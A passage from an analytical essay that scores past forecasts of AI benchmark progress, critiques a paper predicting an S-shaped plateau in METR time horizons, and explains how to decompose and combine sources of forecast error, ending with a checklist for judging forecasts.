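Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts were 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 16 points too low on Cybench and 0.40 too low on RE-Bench. Assuming no change would have given forecasts too low by 9 points, 47 points and 0.52. Their method beat this baseline on all three benchmarks, but by a wide margin only on Cybench. The survey median was slightly worse on the first two benchmarks and almost exactly right on RE-Bench. The low forecasts of 54% and 55% are harder to score because they were for models in the team's own scaffold.

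The team also forecast when agents would match the expert score on RE-Bench. The central date was December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Agents reached that score about a year before the central date. The interval contained the outcome, but it was nearly eight years wide.

The choice of measure can decide whether a forecast looks too high or too low. The RE-Bench score of 1.13 is Gemini 3 Pro's average on five of the seven problems. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 averages 0.62 when results are marked only as pass or fail. The forecast of 0.73 was too low by the first measure but would have been too high by the second. The date of the check matters too. Judged by Anthropic's models alone, the Cybench forecast of 66% looked good until Opus 4.5 came out in November. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 reports Cybench scores of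 82% for that model, on 39 of the 40 challenges, and 60% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Almost all the models used to make these forecasts date from before developers trained models to reason at length. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), a summary of the study, reports that some of the team already thought the estimates were too conservative for this reason. The results on Cybench and RE-Bench support their view.

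The forecast for SWE-bench Verified may have been too high because of faults in the test itself. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers audited 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. If none of those 82 could be solved, the highest possible score would be about 84%, below the forecast of 87%. But the models OpenAI tested had seen some of the problems or solutions in training, which may have raised their scores.

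The best score on this benchmark rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*. The apparent slowdown was therefore probably caused by the limits of the older test.

### A plateau that did not arrive

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued that METR's time horizons might soon level off. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 frontier models, the newest from November 2025. The curve's turning point, after which it gains less each month, fell on 6 June 2025.

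Early data cannot show where a plateau lies, because every S-shaped curve of this kind starts out looking exponential. We can write it as

1/h = 1/E + 1/K

where h is the time horizon, E is the horizon that pure exponential growth would give and K is the ceiling. The curve turns when h reaches half of K. For two different ceilings:

| Exponential growth | With a ceiling of 16 hours | With a ceiling of 160 hours |
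|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 1 hour | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 4 hours | 3.2 hours | 3.9 hours |
| 16 hours | 8 hours | 14.5 hours |
| 64 hours | 12.8 hours | 46 hours |

The three curves differ by less than the uncertainty in METR's measurements until the horizon is several hours long, so all three could fit the early models almost equally well.

Only three of Ge and colleagues' 15 models came out after their turning point, so they had very little data to support it. They also fitted their curve by minimising squared errors in the time horizon rather than in its logarithm. A 10% miss on a 160-minute horizon counts 256 times as much this way as a 10% miss on a 10-minute one, so the newest models largely determined the curve. By this measure, the S-shaped curve had about a twelfth of the error of METR's exponential. But METR had fitted its curve to logarithms,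 and the S-shaped curve had an extra constant. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair and that they tested the curves on the same data they had fitted.

Later models soon passed the implied ceiling. GPT-5 came out two months after the turning point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve passing near it would level off below about four and a half hours. With METR's revised tasks, that limit would be about seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, well above either limit, though the estimate was very uncertain. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was probably longer. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index also kept rising, from 155.1 in December 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026.

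The S-shaped curve was wrong as a forecast, but Ge and colleagues had not offered it as a firm one. They said they wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible. They also fitted a second model, which multiplies a base model's ability by a boost from reasoning and gives each its own S-shaped curve. It stays close to METR's trend until about July 2026 and then flattens unless developers find another breakthrough as large as reasoning. METR still found exponential growth in some capabilities in November, so there is no clear sign of that plateau either. The researchers were right that the data could not rule out a plateau, though it also could not show when one would occur.

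In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander used the paper as his main example of predicting a plateau too early. He accepts that exponential growth always ends, as it did for the airspeed record, but objects to assuming that it ends at the moment of the analysis. He compares the paper to official forecasts that kept predicting solar installations would level off, even as installations kept growing.

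If we know nothing about what drives a trend, Alexander suggests assuming it will last about as long again as it already has. On one version of this rule, a trend that has lasted T years has a t / (T + t) chance of ending within the next t years. If AI's trend began in 2019, it was seven years old in 2026, and its chance of ending within the next two years was 2/9, or about 22%.

That answer depends heavily on when the trend began. If we count from April 2024, when Epoch AI's index sped up, the trend was about two years old in early 2026, and the chance of another change within two years was about 50%. That change could also be a further acceleration. Alexander's rule is a reasonable check on anyone who announces a plateau without explaining its cause, but a poor substitute for estimating how long developers can keep adding compute and finding better methods.

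### Who underestimated progress

Forecasters have more often underestimated AI progress than overestimated it. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Members of the public and superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions) underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd reckons that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

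In a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025, Todd predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics, would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the panel. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he predicted 23% for the end of 2026, but models reached 53% a year earlier.

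Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. He was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought too much in percentage points. On an S-shaped curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Even the right scale would not have settled the forecast for FrontierMath. The best score was 2% in December 2024, but jumped to 24% when OpenAI announced o3 that month. It was 40.7% a year later. We can extend the growth in the odds, s / (1 − s), where s is the score:

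| Starting score | Growth in the odds during 2025 | Forecast for December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, before o3 | 34-fold | 96% |
| 24%, after o3 | 2.2-fold | 60% |

The higher forecast was much closer, but in December 2025 a forecaster would have needed a reason to expect another jump as large as o3's.

Todd's claim about "almost everyone" has exceptions. He estimates that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed in the *AI 2027* scenario, and his own forecast of AI companies' revenue may prove too high. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, members of the group behind that scenario also expected more progress in 2025 on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench than occurred, though one of them still ranked 10th of 413 in the survey.

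The people in that survey also predicted benchmark results more accurately than effects outside benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They gave chances of 60%, 30% and 65% that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for cybersecurity, for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three. The average squared error of those probabilities is (0.4² + 0.7² + 0.35²) / 3 ≈ 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

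### Finding the source of an error

Sampling noise can make a forecast miss even when the trend is right. If we treat the tasks as a random sample, a score of about 81% has a standard error of 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems and about 6 points on 39 Cybench challenges. Noise could therefore explain part of the 16-point miss on Cybench, but probably not most of it.

The forecaster may also have chosen the wrong curve, as Ge and colleagues seem to have done. One can check by fitting several curves to the original data and comparing their forecasts. If the forecasts differ, the published interval should have covered them all.

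A forecast can be wrong because the recipe changed, which alters how much ability developers get from the same resources. This happened to forecasts based on older models when reasoning models arrived. A forecast can also be wrong because developers had more or less compute than the forecaster assumed, even though the old relationship between resources and ability still holds. Faster revenue growth, for example, can let developers buy more chips. To check for this second kind of error, the forecaster can rerun the forecast with the amount of compute that developers actually used. If the new forecast matches the outcome, the error came from the compute assumption.

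Poor measurement affects the outcome as well as the forecast. SWE-bench Verified, for example, had faulty and leaked problems. The remedy is to correct the test or use a new one, then score the models again.

### Putting two errors in one interval

When two errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, their squares add:

total standard error = √(s₁² + s₂²)

Suppose a forecaster expects a score of 50% in two years on a benchmark with 200 questions. Sampling noise has a standard error of 3.5 points. The slope of the trend is uncertain by 4 points a year, or 8 points over two years. Together they give a standard error of √(3.5² + 8²) ≈ 8.7 points and a 95% interval from 33% to 67%. Even adding enough questions to make the sampling noise negligible would narrow the interval only to 34% to 66%.

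A typical error from a backtest already includes sampling noise, because the backtest compares predictions with measured scores. A forecaster who adds sampling noise to that error counts the noise twice.

A change in the recipe needs separate treatment because it either happens or does not. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a new method that adds 25 points. The forecast is then a mixture of two bell curves, one centred on 50% with a weight of three quarters and the other on 75% with a weight of one quarter. The 95% interval runs from about 34% to 86%. Its upper end is 19 points higher than without the new method, and its lower end has barely moved. A forecaster who considered only the noise and the slope would have been surprised by any score above 67%.

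### Questions to ask about a forecast

- Did the forecaster publish it before the result was known, with a date, a benchmark, a scoring rule and a limit on the model's tools and reasoning?
- How well did the method predict models that the forecaster had hidden from it, and did that test look as far ahead as the forecast does?
- How many other methods did the forecaster try?
- Does it beat assuming no change, and assuming last year's rate of progress?
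- How wide is the interval, and how often have this forecaster's earlier intervals contained the outcome?
- Would another curve that fits the same data give a very different answer?
- What does the forecast assume about compute, and how much room does it leave for a new training method?
- Can models still improve on the test, or have they reached the limit set by its faulty questions?
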